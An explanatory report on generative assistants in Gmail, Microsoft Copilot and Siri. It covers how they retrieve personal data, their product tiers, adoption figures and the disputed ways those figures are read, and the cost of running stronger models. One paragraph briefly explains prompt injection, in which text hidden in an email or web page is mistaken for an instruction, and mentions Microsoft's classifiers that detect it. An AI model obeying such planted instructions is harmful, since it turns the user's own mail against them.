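# AI assistants built into Gmail, Copilot and Siri: how much they are used, and why uptake has fallen short of expectations

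## How assistants built into everyday products work

A built-in assistant is a generative AI assistant inside a product people already use for something else, such as a mail program, an office suite or a phone. Google has added one to Gmail, Microsoft has added Copilot to Outlook, Word and its other Microsoft 365 apps, and Apple has rebuilt Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, with generative AI. A standalone assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a product of its own. Both kinds run on a large language model (LLM), a program, trained on enormous amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives.

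Built-in assistants differ from others mostly in the software around the model. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a review of Apple's current phone and tablet software, credits the new Siri with advantages that no outside company can match on an iPhone: it comes with the device, it stores knowledge about the owner, and it can fetch data from the owner's apps and act in them. The assistants in Gmail and Microsoft 365 have a similar advantage with the mail and files that people keep there.

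A small request is enough to show the machinery. Somebody wants to know what day the plumber is coming. The plumber gave a date weeks ago, deep in a thread of old mail, and the person remembers neither the plumber's name nor the subject line. (Google picked nearly the same case for its own announcement, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, where the user wants to know which plumber quoted for a bathroom a year earlier.)

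### From the question to the answer

Each product has its own ways to start a request. In Gmail, users can type a question into the search box and get a short answer, called an "AI Overview", above the matching emails. The availability table in Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* lists this feature only for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers and some business customers, in English and in the United States. Business customers can also ask questions in a panel beside their mail. Microsoft users type into a chat box in Outlook or the separate Copilot app. iPhone users can say "Hey Siri", press the side button or swipe down from the top of the screen (Apple, 2026). On a Mac, the assistant is in Spotlight, the operating system's search box. Some features run without a request, such as Gmail's summary of a long thread when the user opens it.

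The next step is to search for the mail. The model was not trained on this person's mailbox, and years of mail are too much to send with every question. Ordinary search software therefore has to find a few relevant messages and pass them to the model with the question. This fetched material, drawn from the user's own mail, files, calendar and screen content, is the personal context. Microsoft calls tying an answer to it "grounding".

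Microsoft's Copilot searches through Microsoft Graph, the interface Microsoft's programs use to reach a user's mail, chats, documents and meetings. According to Microsoft, when a user enters a prompt in an app, Copilot fetches material through Graph, adds it to the prompt and sends the result to the model, and the answer then appears in the app. Microsoft says Graph data has a lexical index, which matches words, and a semantic index, which matches meaning. With the semantic index, a question about a plumber can turn up a message about a leak under the sink that never uses the word "plumber". Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user already has permission to open, which matters in a company where thousands of people keep files on the same system.

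Spataro (2026) writes in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Microsoft 365 takes in 90 billion emails a week, and argues that giving a model access to all this is not enough because the hard part is picking out what matters for the task. Spataro is a Microsoft executive, and the argument introduces a Microsoft product, Work IQ, which selects and connects a worker's data for Copilot. Users can switch Work IQ off, but without this search step the model can't answer questions about their mail. In Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat's New Look*, the trainer switched it off and asked for a colleague's latest emails, and Copilot replied that it had no access to the inbox.

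Gemini is Google's name for its models and for the assistants that run on them. Google says that in Workspace, its suite for organisations, Gemini uses the prompt and any relevant content the user has permission to see. *The life of a prompt*, a page by the Workspace reseller Suitebriar, gives the example of summarising a quarter's sales, for which Gemini might draw on particular emails, earlier presentations and related documents.

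Apple does this part on the phone. A "system orchestrator" receives the request and calls on other components as needed. One is the Spotlight index, which covers messages, mail, photos and so on. Another is the App Toolbox, which gives access to the actions that apps offer. Both work entirely on the device, according to Apple. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, adds in an interview reposted as Infinity Compliance's *Inside Apple’s AI architecture* that the orchestrator also draws on what is on the screen, so a user with the plumber's mail open could simply ask about "this". Apps from other companies are searchable in this way only if their developers have connected them to Spotlight. If the plumber wrote through an app whose developer has not done so, the message is missing from the index. (Microsoft has an orchestrator too. Connell, in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*, describes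 it as the part that works out what information a prompt needs, fetches it and deals with the model.)

The vendor then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's request, for instance to keep answers short or to name the mail an answer came from. Microsoft's documents use the term "enriched prompt" for a similar idea, a request with extra instructions attached. The model receives one long text made of instructions, a few old mails and a question about a plumber. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material to read. A stranger can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding a sentence in a mail or web page that the model mistakes for an instruction.

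Vendors increasingly use model routing, which automatically chooses a model for each request by trading quality against speed and cost. Microsoft's version, "Auto", chooses both a model and an amount of effort. Spataro adds that employees can choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model themselves if their employer allows it. Google says Gemini 3 powers many of Gmail's new features. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, and a mass-market product does not necessarily use one for every request. The quality gap is the difference between the product's answer and the best available model's answer on the same task.

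The model Siri uses for a request also determines where the request is processed. Apple has two on-device models, which are small models that run on the phone or computer. The basic one has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. The advanced one has 20 billion, more than a phone's working memory can comfortably hold. The phone therefore keeps the whole model in flash storage, where it also stores photos and apps, and copies into working memory only the parts that suit the request, between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time. Other models of this general type would need to copy parts for every word, which is too slow from flash, so Apple's model selects them at the start of a prompt and changes the selection only occasionally while generating the response.

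Heavier requests go from the phone to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers on which, according to Apple, nobody, including Apple, can store or look at the user's data. Apple's most capable model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres under the same guarantees. Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* describes a system that gives priority to processing on the phone and passes on more complex work. According to the consultancy Thoughtworks, not Apple, a small local model acts as a filter, and requests go to the server when they involve long texts, several steps of reasoning or several sources to combine. If that is right, the request about the plumber's date could well be handled on the phone, while a comparison of three plumbers' quotes, including call-out fees, would probably go to the server.

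The model then writes its answer, such as "Thursday at nine", which can only be as good as the emails the search found. If the plumber first proposed Tuesday and moved the visit to Thursday in a later email, a search that returns only the first email will very likely lead the model to answer "Tuesday", in an equally fluent sentence. Microsoft warns users that Copilot may fall back on a more general answer when it finds no relevant source, and that it can give an outdated answer when directed to an old version of a file.

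Safety filters check both what goes into the model and what comes out. Microsoft says consumer Copilot uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to catch harmful content in what users submit and what the system generates. In the business products, other classifiers look for what Microsoft calls "cross-prompt" injections, the hidden instructions described above. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, safety checks run throughout Copilot Chat, a version for workplaces, and the system stores a copy of the prompt and answer before returning the answer to the user, so that the employer can audit them later. Apple uses separate guardrail models for different languages. A question about a plumber should pass through these checks without the user noticing them.

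The assistants differ more in their outputs than in their inputs. Gmail shows its answer above the emails that match the search. Copilot gives citations that the user can open and check. Siri can speak or display its answer, and it can also act in other apps through the App Toolbox. Apple's examples include drafting an email, editing and sharing a set of photos, and adding a recipe to Notes after a text about a potluck. Gmail offers a more limited version of this with Suggested Replies, which drafts a response for the user to approve before it is sent.

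### Products that share a name

Whether the plumber question works depends on which product the person has, and the names are little help. Microsoft's names are the most confusing. For years its paid product for workplaces was "Microsoft 365 Copilot", which is still the clearer name. Microsoft now sells that licence as "Microsoft Copilot" and calls its free consumer assistant "Microsoft Copilot (free)". Until August 2026 there were also two apps with nearly identical icons, one for consumers and one for Microsoft 365. Microsoft then began to merge them and renamed the Microsoft 365 app "Microsoft Copilot" as well (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*).

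The two Copilot apps have merged under a new icon, but much stays the same. Microsoft says that work and personal accounts remain separate within the single app and that data does not flow between them. Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) reports that Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook is unaffected, and that a background colour now shows people which account they are in.

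The data Copilot can use at work depends mainly on whether the worker has a paid licence. Without the licence, workers with an eligible business subscription get Copilot Chat at no extra charge, and it bases its answers on the public web. When a worker asks it about a supplier, it sends a few words drawn from the prompt to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, without the user's identity. Workers can also paste in or upload a document themselves. Microsoft's comparison table limits work data to uploaded files for people without the licence, but it also lists "Copilot in Outlook" as included for everyone and does not specify how much of the mailbox it can use.

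Google uses the name "Gemini" for a family of models, a standalone app and the features inside Gmail. According to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, the privacy commitments of Workspace also cover the built-in features, but the app has separate rules that allow Google to use data to train models.

The old Siri, launched in 2011, mostly carried out short commands, such as setting a timer. Apple Intelligence, introduced in 2024, is Apple's name for the generative AI features across its devices. Siri AI is the rebuilt assistant of September 2026. Apple developed its models with Google, and Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models were used in training them. Asking Siri AI a question is still not the same as using the Gemini app.

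| Product | Who gets it | Can it find the plumber's date in old mail? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Copilot | Anyone, free | Only if the user connects a mail account |
| Copilot in Microsoft 365 Personal, Family and Premium | The owner of the subscription, with limits on use | Yes, in Outlook |
| Copilot Chat | Workers with an eligible business subscription | Not across work data; the worker can upload the text |
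| Paid Microsoft 365 Copilot | Workers whose employer buys the add-on licence | Yes |
| Gemini app | Anyone, free or paid | Only if the user links Gmail to it |
| Gemini inside Gmail | Depends on plan, language and country | Yes, on the plans that include questions to the inbox |
| Old Siri | Owners of Apple devices | No |
| Siri AI | Owners of newer Apple devices | Yes |

### Installed bases and launch dates

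An assistant's installed base is everyone who uses the host product, whether or not they use the assistant. Gmail has 3 billion users, according to the Google announcement that mentions the plumber. Microsoft 365 has about 450 million seats at organisations, according to an internal Microsoft memo cited in Collab365's *Microsoft will fold every Copilot product into one app this August* (2026). Apple reported more than 2.35 billion active devices in January 2025, but many people own several, so that figure is not directly comparable with Gmail's.

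Not everyone who uses a product can get its assistant. Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or a newer model, and *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only* (Christoffel, 2026) lists the supported models of Apple's other devices. At launch, Apple did not offer Siri AI on iPhones or iPads in the European Union, or on any device in China. Gmail's free AI features for personal accounts are available only in the United States.

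Two narrower counts, paid seats and active users, come closer to actual use. A paid seat is a licence bought for one worker, who may never have opened the assistant. An active user is a person who used the assistant at least once in a given period, such as a day or a week. A monthly figure is normally larger than a daily one for the same product, so any count of active users needs to include the period.

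Launch dates need similar care, because a company may announce a product long before most customers can have it. Vendors also like a staged rollout, in which a small group gets a feature first and larger groups follow, with a chance to stop if something goes wrong. Google gave its AI Inbox, a daily digest of to-dos, to "trusted testers" before anyone else. The main dates are these:

- **March 2023:** Google announces AI writing features for Gmail and Docs, and Microsoft announces Microsoft 365 Copilot in the same week.
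- **26 September 2023:** Copilot arrives in Windows 11, the date given by Edwards, in *Microsoft copilot unified windows 11 apps launch date*.
- **1 November 2023:** Microsoft 365 Copilot goes on general sale to large organisations.
- **June 2024:** Apple introduces Apple Intelligence and promises a more personal Siri, which then slips by about two years.
- **January 2026:** Google brings AI Overviews to Gmail and makes its drafting tool, Help Me Write, free for personal accounts in the United States.
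- **8 June 2026:** Apple presents Siri AI and gives developers a test version.
- **August 2026:** Microsoft starts to merge its two Copilot apps, with a small group of users first.
- **14 September 2026:** Apple releases Siri AI to the public, for devices set to English. An update with more languages follows on 26 October.
- **25 September 2026:** Microsoft unveils a larger Copilot app that combines chat, coding and "Autopilot", a feature for handing over whole tasks, as described by Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*.
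- **17 November 2026:** Microsoft makes the app's new start page, Home, generally available and begins to release Autopilot to customers in its early-access programme.

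## What was expected and what the usage figures show

Whether uptake has fallen short depends on whose expectations are used. None of the three companies announced a user target at launch, though all three promised a great deal. In March 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presented Copilot as the next major step in how people use computers and predicted a new wave of productivity growth. Google announced its writing features the same week, for products that already had billions of users. In June 2024 Apple said Apple Intelligence would transform what people could do with its devices. That September it launched the iPhone 16 as a phone designed around Apple Intelligence, several weeks before customers could use any of it.

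In 2023 the investment bank Piper Sandler estimated that Copilot could bring in more than $10 billion a year by 2026. At Microsoft's list price of $30 per worker per month, that would require about 28 million paid seats. In July 2024 Morgan Stanley forecast that Apple would sell nearly 500 million iPhones over two years. It reasoned that most phones then in use could not run Apple Intelligence, so their owners would want to upgrade.

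The iPhone forecast turned out to be a poor test of the assistant, because one can't infer much about demand for Siri from iPhone sales. Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018, so outsiders have to go by revenue. iPhone revenue grew by about 4% in the fiscal year to September 2025, which doesn't suggest a rush to upgrade. It then jumped by 23% in the last quarter of 2025, when Apple still hadn't released the promised Siri, so people evidently had other reasons to buy a phone.

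Copilot is easier to check because Microsoft sells it separately. Law (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, writes that Microsoft's AI spending had raised two questions for most of two years, whether people were paying and whether they were using what they had paid for. These questions need separate answers. Access means that the assistant is available to the worker. Purchase means that somebody, usually the employer, has paid for it. Trial means that the worker has used it at least once, and habit means that the worker keeps using it. Most of the confusion about Copilot's numbers comes from treating a figure for one of these as a figure for another.

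### Copilot's paid seats

On 28 January 2026, more than two years after sales began, Microsoft told investors that it had 15 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats (Microsoft, 2026). This was the first count it had given (Foley, 2026). It reported more than 20 million seats at the end of April and more than 30 million at the end of July (Microsoft, 2026). The table compares these counts with January's total of roughly 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats.

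| Date | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million seats | What Microsoft said about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% | Daily active users up tenfold in a year |
| 29 April 2026 | Over 20 million | 4.4% | Weekly engagement at the same level as Outlook |
| 29 July 2026 | Over 30 million | 6.7% | Weekly engagement on par with Outlook and Teams |
| 28 October 2026 | No new count | Unknown | Daily users up nearly 50% in a quarter |

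The total number of commercial seats was itself growing by about 6% a year, so the true share in July was probably nearer 6.5%.

Microsoft added about 5 million seats between January and April and about 10 million between April and July. Earlier totals are less certain. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) took Microsoft to mean that the number of seats had grown by 160% in a year, which would put it just under 6 million in January 2025. But Nadella referred to "seat adds", the seats sold in the quarter, and in April Microsoft again gave a growth rate for additions. If the 160% was also for additions, the January 2025 total can't be calculated from it.

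Organisations buy these seats in very large blocks. In July Microsoft named 14 organisations whose purchases or planned deployments come to about 2 million seats, including 505,000 at NHS England and 400,000 at the accounting firm EY. The NHS was still rolling Copilot out, so some of its 505,000 people presumably had no licence yet, let alone used Copilot regularly. A few hundred such decisions can change the seat count by millions, but the change mainly reflects what purchasing departments think.

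EY bought its seats as part of E7, a suite that combines Copilot with Microsoft's E5 subscription and tools for managing identities and AI agents. Two months after E7 launched, customers had bought millions of seats. Microsoft did not say how many of the 30 million Copilot seats came through E7. An employer that buys E7 mainly for its security software also gets Copilot, so a bundled seat is weaker evidence of demand for the assistant than a Copilot seat bought on its own.

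Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm that follows the company, reports that many customers pay 20% to 40% less than the $30 list price. Office 365 IT Pros calculated that 15 million seats are worth $5.4 billion a year at the list price. At the same price, 30 million are worth $10.8 billion. If every customer had a discount of 20% to 40%, the 30 million would bring in between $6.5 billion and $8.6 billion.

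Piper Sandler's forecast therefore held up better than the headlines about Copilot suggest. In January 2026 Microsoft had about half the seats the forecast implied, and by July it had slightly more than the full number, though probably for less money. The disappointment came instead from comparing sales with the launch promises and the enormous installed base, and some of it came from inside the company. Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, wrote in an internal memo that the product has to "earn the right to exist", according to a report by The Information cited in Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying*.

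### A share of all seats, not of Copilot Chat users

The most widely quoted figure in early 2026 was 3.3%. Foley correctly describes it as the share of commercial Microsoft 365 customers with a paid Copilot licence (15 million out of 450 million).

Several outlets changed what the 3.3% figure meant. TechRadar's *Barely any Microsoft 365 users are actually paying for Copilot* contrasts the 15 million paid seats with "450 million free users". Windows Central's *Only 3.3 percent of Microsoft 365 users pay for Copilot* likewise puts the number of people with free access to the chatbot at roughly 450 million. Both drew on The Register, which had presented 3.3% as the share of Copilot Chat users who pay.

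The 450 million are seats for Microsoft 365 as a whole, so they include people who use it for email and have never opened Copilot Chat. Microsoft said only that Chat has "multiples more" users than the paid product has seats. If that meant 45 million people without a paid licence, the 15 million with one would make up 25% of everyone using either version. If it meant 150 million, they would make up about 9%. Nobody outside Microsoft knows the true share, which may fall outside this range, but 3.3% would require more than 430 million people to be using the free version. Counting every Microsoft 365 seat as a Chat user makes Chat look much more popular than anyone has shown it to be, and makes its users look much less likely to pay.

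The 3.3% figure is a share of all seats, and the share among office workers must be higher. Microsoft says the growth in its commercial seats comes primarily from small and medium businesses and from frontline workers, its term for people such as shop and factory staff who mostly don't work at a desk. An assistant for drafting documents and summarising meetings is less useful to frontline workers. Microsoft didn't give the split on its calls, but if, for illustration, a third of the 450 million seats belonged to these workers, January's 15 million would be 5% of the remainder.

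In November 2026, Microsoft also began to limit some Copilot features for workers without the paid licence, first at organisations with up to 2,000 seats and a week later at larger ones. According to *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026), Chat stays part of the subscription, administrators can neither see nor change the limits, and Microsoft doesn't publish the thresholds. Some employers may now buy licences because the free version has become less dependable, so a jump in paid seats after November would be harder to interpret than the one in July.

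### The estimate that 1% use paid Copilot every week

A lower estimate began to circulate in July 2026 and appears in both *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) and Windows Latest. In April, Copilot had 20 million paid seats, or 4.4% of the installed base of 450 million. If 20% to 30% of the people with a licence use Copilot in a given week, that is 4 to 6 million people, or 0.9% to 1.3% of the installed base.

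The multiplication is correct, and the seat count comes from Microsoft. The rest depends on the 20% to 30% figure, which is very hard to trace. Vivek credits it to "enterprise surveys" in "a new report". Windows Latest credits "an industry report" and gives no publisher, sample size or dates. It also mentions that the magazine Fortune had put a number on Copilot's paying users, so the story may have reached the technology press through Fortune, but that doesn't identify a survey. It is unclear whether the surveys asked workers about their own habits or asked IT managers to guess at other people's, and whether they covered a few hundred companies or a dozen.

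The estimate was also out of date within weeks. At the end of July there were 30 million seats. If the same 20% to 30% were used weekly, there would be 6 to 9 million weekly users, or 1.3% to 2% of the base. This assumes that people with new licences use Copilot as often as people with old ones. They might use it less because they have had little training, or more because the product had improved by the time they got it.

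Microsoft's own claims seem to contradict the view that uptake has fallen short. It says that customers now reach "high usage" within days, where this used to take months. High usage means that more than 80% of a customer's Copilot users are active in a month. UC Today's *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* (2026) quotes Nadella telling an analyst that this time is measured from when the customer buys the licence.

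Both figures can be true because one is weekly and the other monthly. In the usage reports that Microsoft provides to administrators, a person counts as active after submitting a single message in the chat window. In a company with 1,000 licences, 250 people might use Copilot every week and another 600 might try it once a month, spread evenly over the four weeks. The monthly rate would be 85%, which Microsoft would call high usage, but only 400 people would be active in any one week, and only 250 of them would use it every week. Microsoft also reported how long customers take to reach the 80% mark without saying how many reach it, so its figure leaves out any customer that never does.

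Records from Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, offer another way to check the 1% estimate. Microsoft said in April that Purview had audited 35 billion Copilot interactions, and in July that the total had passed 50 billion. That is about 15 billion in a quarter, or more than a billion a week. If 5 million people had produced them all, each would have had about 230 interactions a week, which is a lot for people typing questions. Office 365 IT Pros calls the Purview number meaningless as a guide to paid use, because Purview records every Copilot interaction, including those of people on the free version. That objection is fair, and Microsoft doesn't explain what counts as an interaction. (In January it said that Purview had audited 24 billion "this quarter", which is hard to reconcile with a total of 35 billion three months later unless the 24 billion was also a running total.) Still,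 a billion interactions a week means that free users and automated agents account for most of the activity, that the 1% estimate is too low, or both.

### Engagement "on par with Outlook"

Microsoft's boldest claim about habitual use of Copilot concerns weekly engagement. In April Nadella said it had reached the same level as Outlook's, and in July he added Teams to the comparison. Office workers have Outlook open all day, so the claim would be remarkable if it meant, as most listeners probably assumed, that people use Copilot as much as Outlook.

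Microsoft didn't say what it meant by "engagement", which could mean the number of days a week someone opens the product, the minutes they spend in it or the number of things they do there. The comparison depends even more on whose use is averaged. For example, if 100 workers have Copilot licences, all 100 might use Outlook and 25 might use Copilot, both groups on an average of four days a week. Copilot's engagement then equals Outlook's if Microsoft averages over the people who used each product that week, but is a quarter of Outlook's if it averages over everyone with a licence. So even this claim is compatible with the surveys' 20% to 30%.

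The day after the July call, Microsoft repeated the comparison in an article, *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed*. Several of the article's ten footnotes are careful. In one, Microsoft explains that a figure for people who use several Copilot features counts monthly active users who used at least two features over a 28-day period, in June 2025 and June 2026. But the footnote to the Outlook comparison reads only "Microsoft Q4 Earnings call". Microsoft doesn't define the measure of use there, which is a reason not to rely on the claim.

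On the October earnings call, Nadella said that daily users had risen nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), but he didn't give the starting number. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, confirms that the company disclosed no new user numbers for Copilot. A 50% rise could be from 2 million daily users to 3 million or from 20 million to 30 million.

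It isn't even certain which users he meant. In January Microsoft had given two separate growth rates, nearly threefold for daily users of the consumer Copilot app and tenfold for Microsoft 365 Copilot. By October it was merging the two apps, as Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*, describes, and Nadella introduced the new figure just after calling Copilot one product for business and consumers. The 50% may cover paid licences, free workplace users, people at home or all of these together. (Sensor Tower's estimate of about 6 million daily users in February 2026, which UC Today sets against the Outlook claim, is for the Copilot app. It has nothing to do with the 4 to 6 million weekly users above.)

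If the figure refers mainly to people with paid licences, growth in licence sales could explain much of it. Paid seats grew by half between April and July. Large employers take a while to hand out licences after buying them, so daily users could well grow by half in the following quarter without any worker becoming keener on Copilot. Microsoft reported that conversations per user nearly doubled in the year to July, which suggests that each person was using it more. But it didn't say whether "user" means everyone with a licence or only those who were active. If it means only active users, the average also rises when occasional users stop using Copilot.

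### Siri's requests and Gmail's 70%

Apple's best-known figure for Siri use is 2.5 billion requests a day, which doesn't show how many people make them. That averages about one request a day for each of the more than 2.5 billion active devices Apple reported in January 2026, but people who set kitchen timers on a HomePod may make dozens while others make none.

The bigger problem is that "Siri" covers both the old assistant and the new one. Apple already put Siri at 1.5 billion requests a day in June 2024, before it had released any generative features. Asking an iPhone 12 to call home counts the same as asking Siri AI to find a date in old mail. Siri AI is limited to certain places and devices, so a great many requests still come from people who can't use it. Apple has published no count of Siri AI users, so there is no way to tell whether the rebuilt assistant has changed anyone's habits.

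In 2024 Google said that 70% of the enterprise users who use Help Me Write in Gmail or Docs end up using its suggestions. Google did not say what share of workers try the tool, so the figure does not show how widely it is used. The share of all workers who use a suggestion would be 35% if half of them asked for a draft, but 0.7% if one in a hundred did. The figure also describes business customers whose employers were paying extra for Gemini, and they may differ a good deal from the people who got the tool free in their personal Gmail in January 2026.

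Google's closest figure to a usage count is from April 2025, when it said that Workspace was delivering more than 2 billion "AI assists" a month to business users. The figure counts assists rather than people, and it covers the whole suite, so Gmail's share is unknown. Google also no longer has an equivalent of Microsoft's seat count, because in January 2025 it stopped selling Gemini as an add-on to its business plans and included it in them at a higher price. Since then, every customer on those plans has paid for the assistant, including those who didn't want it.

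Copilot's paid seats can overstate use because some licences go unused. A count of active users in Gmail could also overstate it, because Gmail shows automatic thread summaries that people didn't choose to see. If Google counted everyone who had seen one, it could report a huge number of users, many of whom had scrolled past the summary to read the mail.

### What can be said with confidence

Outsiders have reasonably good figures here only for purchases of Copilot. The number of paid seats doubled in the six months to July 2026 but still covered less than 7% of Microsoft's commercial base. Even if every licence holder had used the product every week, more than nine in ten commercial Microsoft 365 seats would have had no weekly user of paid Copilot. The actual number of weekly users was lower than the number of licence holders, probably much lower, but the 1% estimate is too poorly sourced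 to show by how much, and it describes the spring of 2026.

The only figure for free Copilot Chat is a loose lower limit of some multiple of 15 million users in January. No public figure supports even a rough estimate of how many people regularly use Gmail's assistant or Siri AI. The claim that few people use built-in assistants is therefore much better supported for Microsoft's paid product than for Google's and Apple's assistants, where it rests mostly on impressions.

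Microsoft took more than two years to sell the first 15 million seats and six months to sell the next 15 million, at much the same list price and to much the same customers. Whatever held buyers back until early 2026 had either weakened by the summer or begun to matter less to the people who sign the contracts.

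## The view that mass products run weaker models because of cost

One explanation for the slow uptake is that the assistants weren't good enough, because better models cost too much to give to everybody. People who work with AI every day pay for the best models and will wait for an answer. Most other people use AI as a free, fast feature in their email or on their phone. When it drafts a bland reply or misunderstands a question, they reasonably conclude that AI can't do any better, and they stop using it. If that is right, experts and the public disagree about AI largely because they have used different models.

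As someone who works with AI agents all day, Viticci was unimpressed by Siri AI at first and still can't see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. An iPhone owner who has never used ChatGPT has nothing to compare Siri AI with.

According to this explanation, companies run weaker models in mass products because of cost, and people use those products less because the models are weaker. The evidence here concerns only the claim about cost.

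### Speed, memory and money

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a larger model does more arithmetic for each token. Many frontier models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. At 50 tokens a second, a 50-token answer takes one second, but 2,000 tokens of reasoning beforehand would add another 40. That delay is acceptable for someone who wants a contract checked, but far too long for someone searching in Gmail, where the ordinary results appear almost at once.

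On phones, memory is the tighter constraint. According to iDrop News' *Siri Isn't Gemini*, Apple's 3-billion-parameter model runs on devices with 8 GB of memory, while the 20-billion-parameter one needs 12 GB. When Apple announced the models, the only iPhones on sale with 12 GB were the iPhone 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max and Air. An iPhone 16 can therefore run Siri AI, but it uses the smaller model for requests it handles on the device.

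Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, tested the larger of the two on a Mac alongside open models, which anybody can download. Shortly after a long request, Apple's model and its safety models occupied 2 GiB of memory, against about 15 GiB for an open model of the same class. On 20 maths problems, Apple's model used about a third of the energy of the best open model, but it came last of the four in maths. The test shows what Apple gave up to save memory and battery, but not how far its model is behind the best models available, because all four were small enough for a laptop. Apple's guide for developers, which Simon cites, advises against using the on-device model for basic maths, code and logical reasoning.

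Requests that are too hard for the phone go to a server, and each of those costs money. If each of Gmail's 3 billion users made 5 requests a day, the total would be 15 billion. At 0.2 cents per answer, they would cost $30 million a day, or about $11 billion a year. At 2 cents, they would cost $300 million a day, or about $110 billion a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of roughly $130 billion in 2025.

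Those two unit costs are close to real prices from the end of 2025. Suppose a request contains 4,000 tokens (the instructions, a few old emails and the question) and the answer has 200. Google charged developers $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of its fast models, so the request would have cost 0.17 cents. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, so the same request would have cost 2.5 cents, or 7.5 cents with 2,000 tokens of reasoning added. Newer models have since replaced both, and a vendor presumably pays less than list price to run its own model, but a tenfold price difference between a fast model and a top one was not unusual.

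One request a day from one Gmail user in ten is much more realistic than five from every user. At 2 cents each, those 300 million answers would cost $6 million a day, or about $2 billion a year, which Google could afford. The cost argument is therefore strongest for an assistant that nearly everyone uses, but the question is why so few people seem to use these assistants. A vendor may still worry about what the assistant would cost if it became popular, since people would resent losing a better model once they were used to it. Automatic features also cost money whether or not people use them. Gmail, for example, runs a model to summarize a long thread even if nobody reads the summary.

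Apple told analysts on 2 November 2026 that it charges the cost of Siri AI's servers to its Services business, which includes iCloud and the App Store, and that heavy users will be able to buy more capacity. Rijo (2026) notes in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* that Apple did not disclose what the servers cost.

If all 2.5 billion daily Siri requests went to a server, they would cost $5 million a day at 0.2 cents each, or $50 million at 2 cents. The higher figure is about $4.6 billion a quarter. For comparison, Apple expected operating expenses of at most $20.8 billion in the last quarter of 2026, not including these server costs. The real cost must be far lower for now, because the 2.5 billion requests include those to the old Siri.

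### What each tier gets

Subscribers get more AI features in Gmail, but it is hard to tell whether they also get a better model, because Google's feature list doesn't name the models used. In May 2026 the list included thread summaries, Help Me Write and suggested replies for free personal accounts in the United States. Subscribers to AI Plus also got a proofreading tool, and could use the free features in other countries. Answers to questions about the inbox required AI Pro, and AI Inbox required AI Ultra.

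Free Gmail accounts don't include AI search through old mail, so a person with one can't ask Gmail when the plumber is coming and will judge its AI by the summaries and drafts. This supports the idea that people who use free products don't see what the technology can do. But a stronger model wouldn't add the missing search.

Siri AI is free, with a daily allowance for requests that need a server. TechSpot's *Apple iOS 27 brings long-awaited Siri AI overhaul* (2026) mentioned daily limits in June, so Apple did not add them in response to unexpected demand. Hackett's *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (2026) reproduces Apple's table of how the allowance will vary by paid iCloud storage plan from software release 27.3. The 50 GB plan will add nothing, the 200 GB plan will double the allowance, and larger plans will multiply it by 5, 10 or 20.

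The 200 GB plan is also the cheapest one that lets people use Cloud Pro, Apple's most capable model, in Shortcuts, an app for automating tasks. Apple does reserve a better model for paying customers in Shortcuts, but in Siri AI the plans differ only in how much people can use it.

A user who reaches the limit can still use Siri for simple requests. Viticci's *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027* quotes Apple's examples: setting a timer, or texting a friend an address that the user dictates. Looking up the address and working out when to leave home counts as an advanced request, and for that the user has to wait until the limit resets or upgrade.

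Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) notes that Apple calls Siri's usage allowance "generous" but has never given a number. A leaker known as pdfu found a limit of 20 server calls a day per device in a test version of iOS 27.3. According to IT之家's *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026), a Chinese report on the leak, a single question can use two or three calls; finding a nearby bookshop that was open used two. At three calls each, the limit might cover only about seven complicated questions a day. Because the limit is per device, someone who runs out on an iPhone may be able to continue on an iPad.

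Chawake (2026), in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%*, gives the existing free limit as 320 requests a day. The table shows how much one person who used the whole allowance every day would cost Apple in a year, at the two unit costs from the Gmail example and assuming that the 320 requests are also server calls.

| Siri AI user | Server calls a day | Yearly cost at 0.2 cents | Yearly cost at 2 cents |
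|---|---|---|---|
| Free, existing limit | 320 | $234 | $2,336 |
| Free, leaked limit | 20 | $15 | $146 |
| 2 TB plan, leaked limit | 100 | $73 | $730 |

The 2 TB plan costs about $120 a year, which also has to cover the storage. Apple must therefore expect a server call to cost much less than 2 cents, or expect hardly anyone to make 100 a day, and probably both. The leaked numbers come from a test version, and Apple could change them before release.

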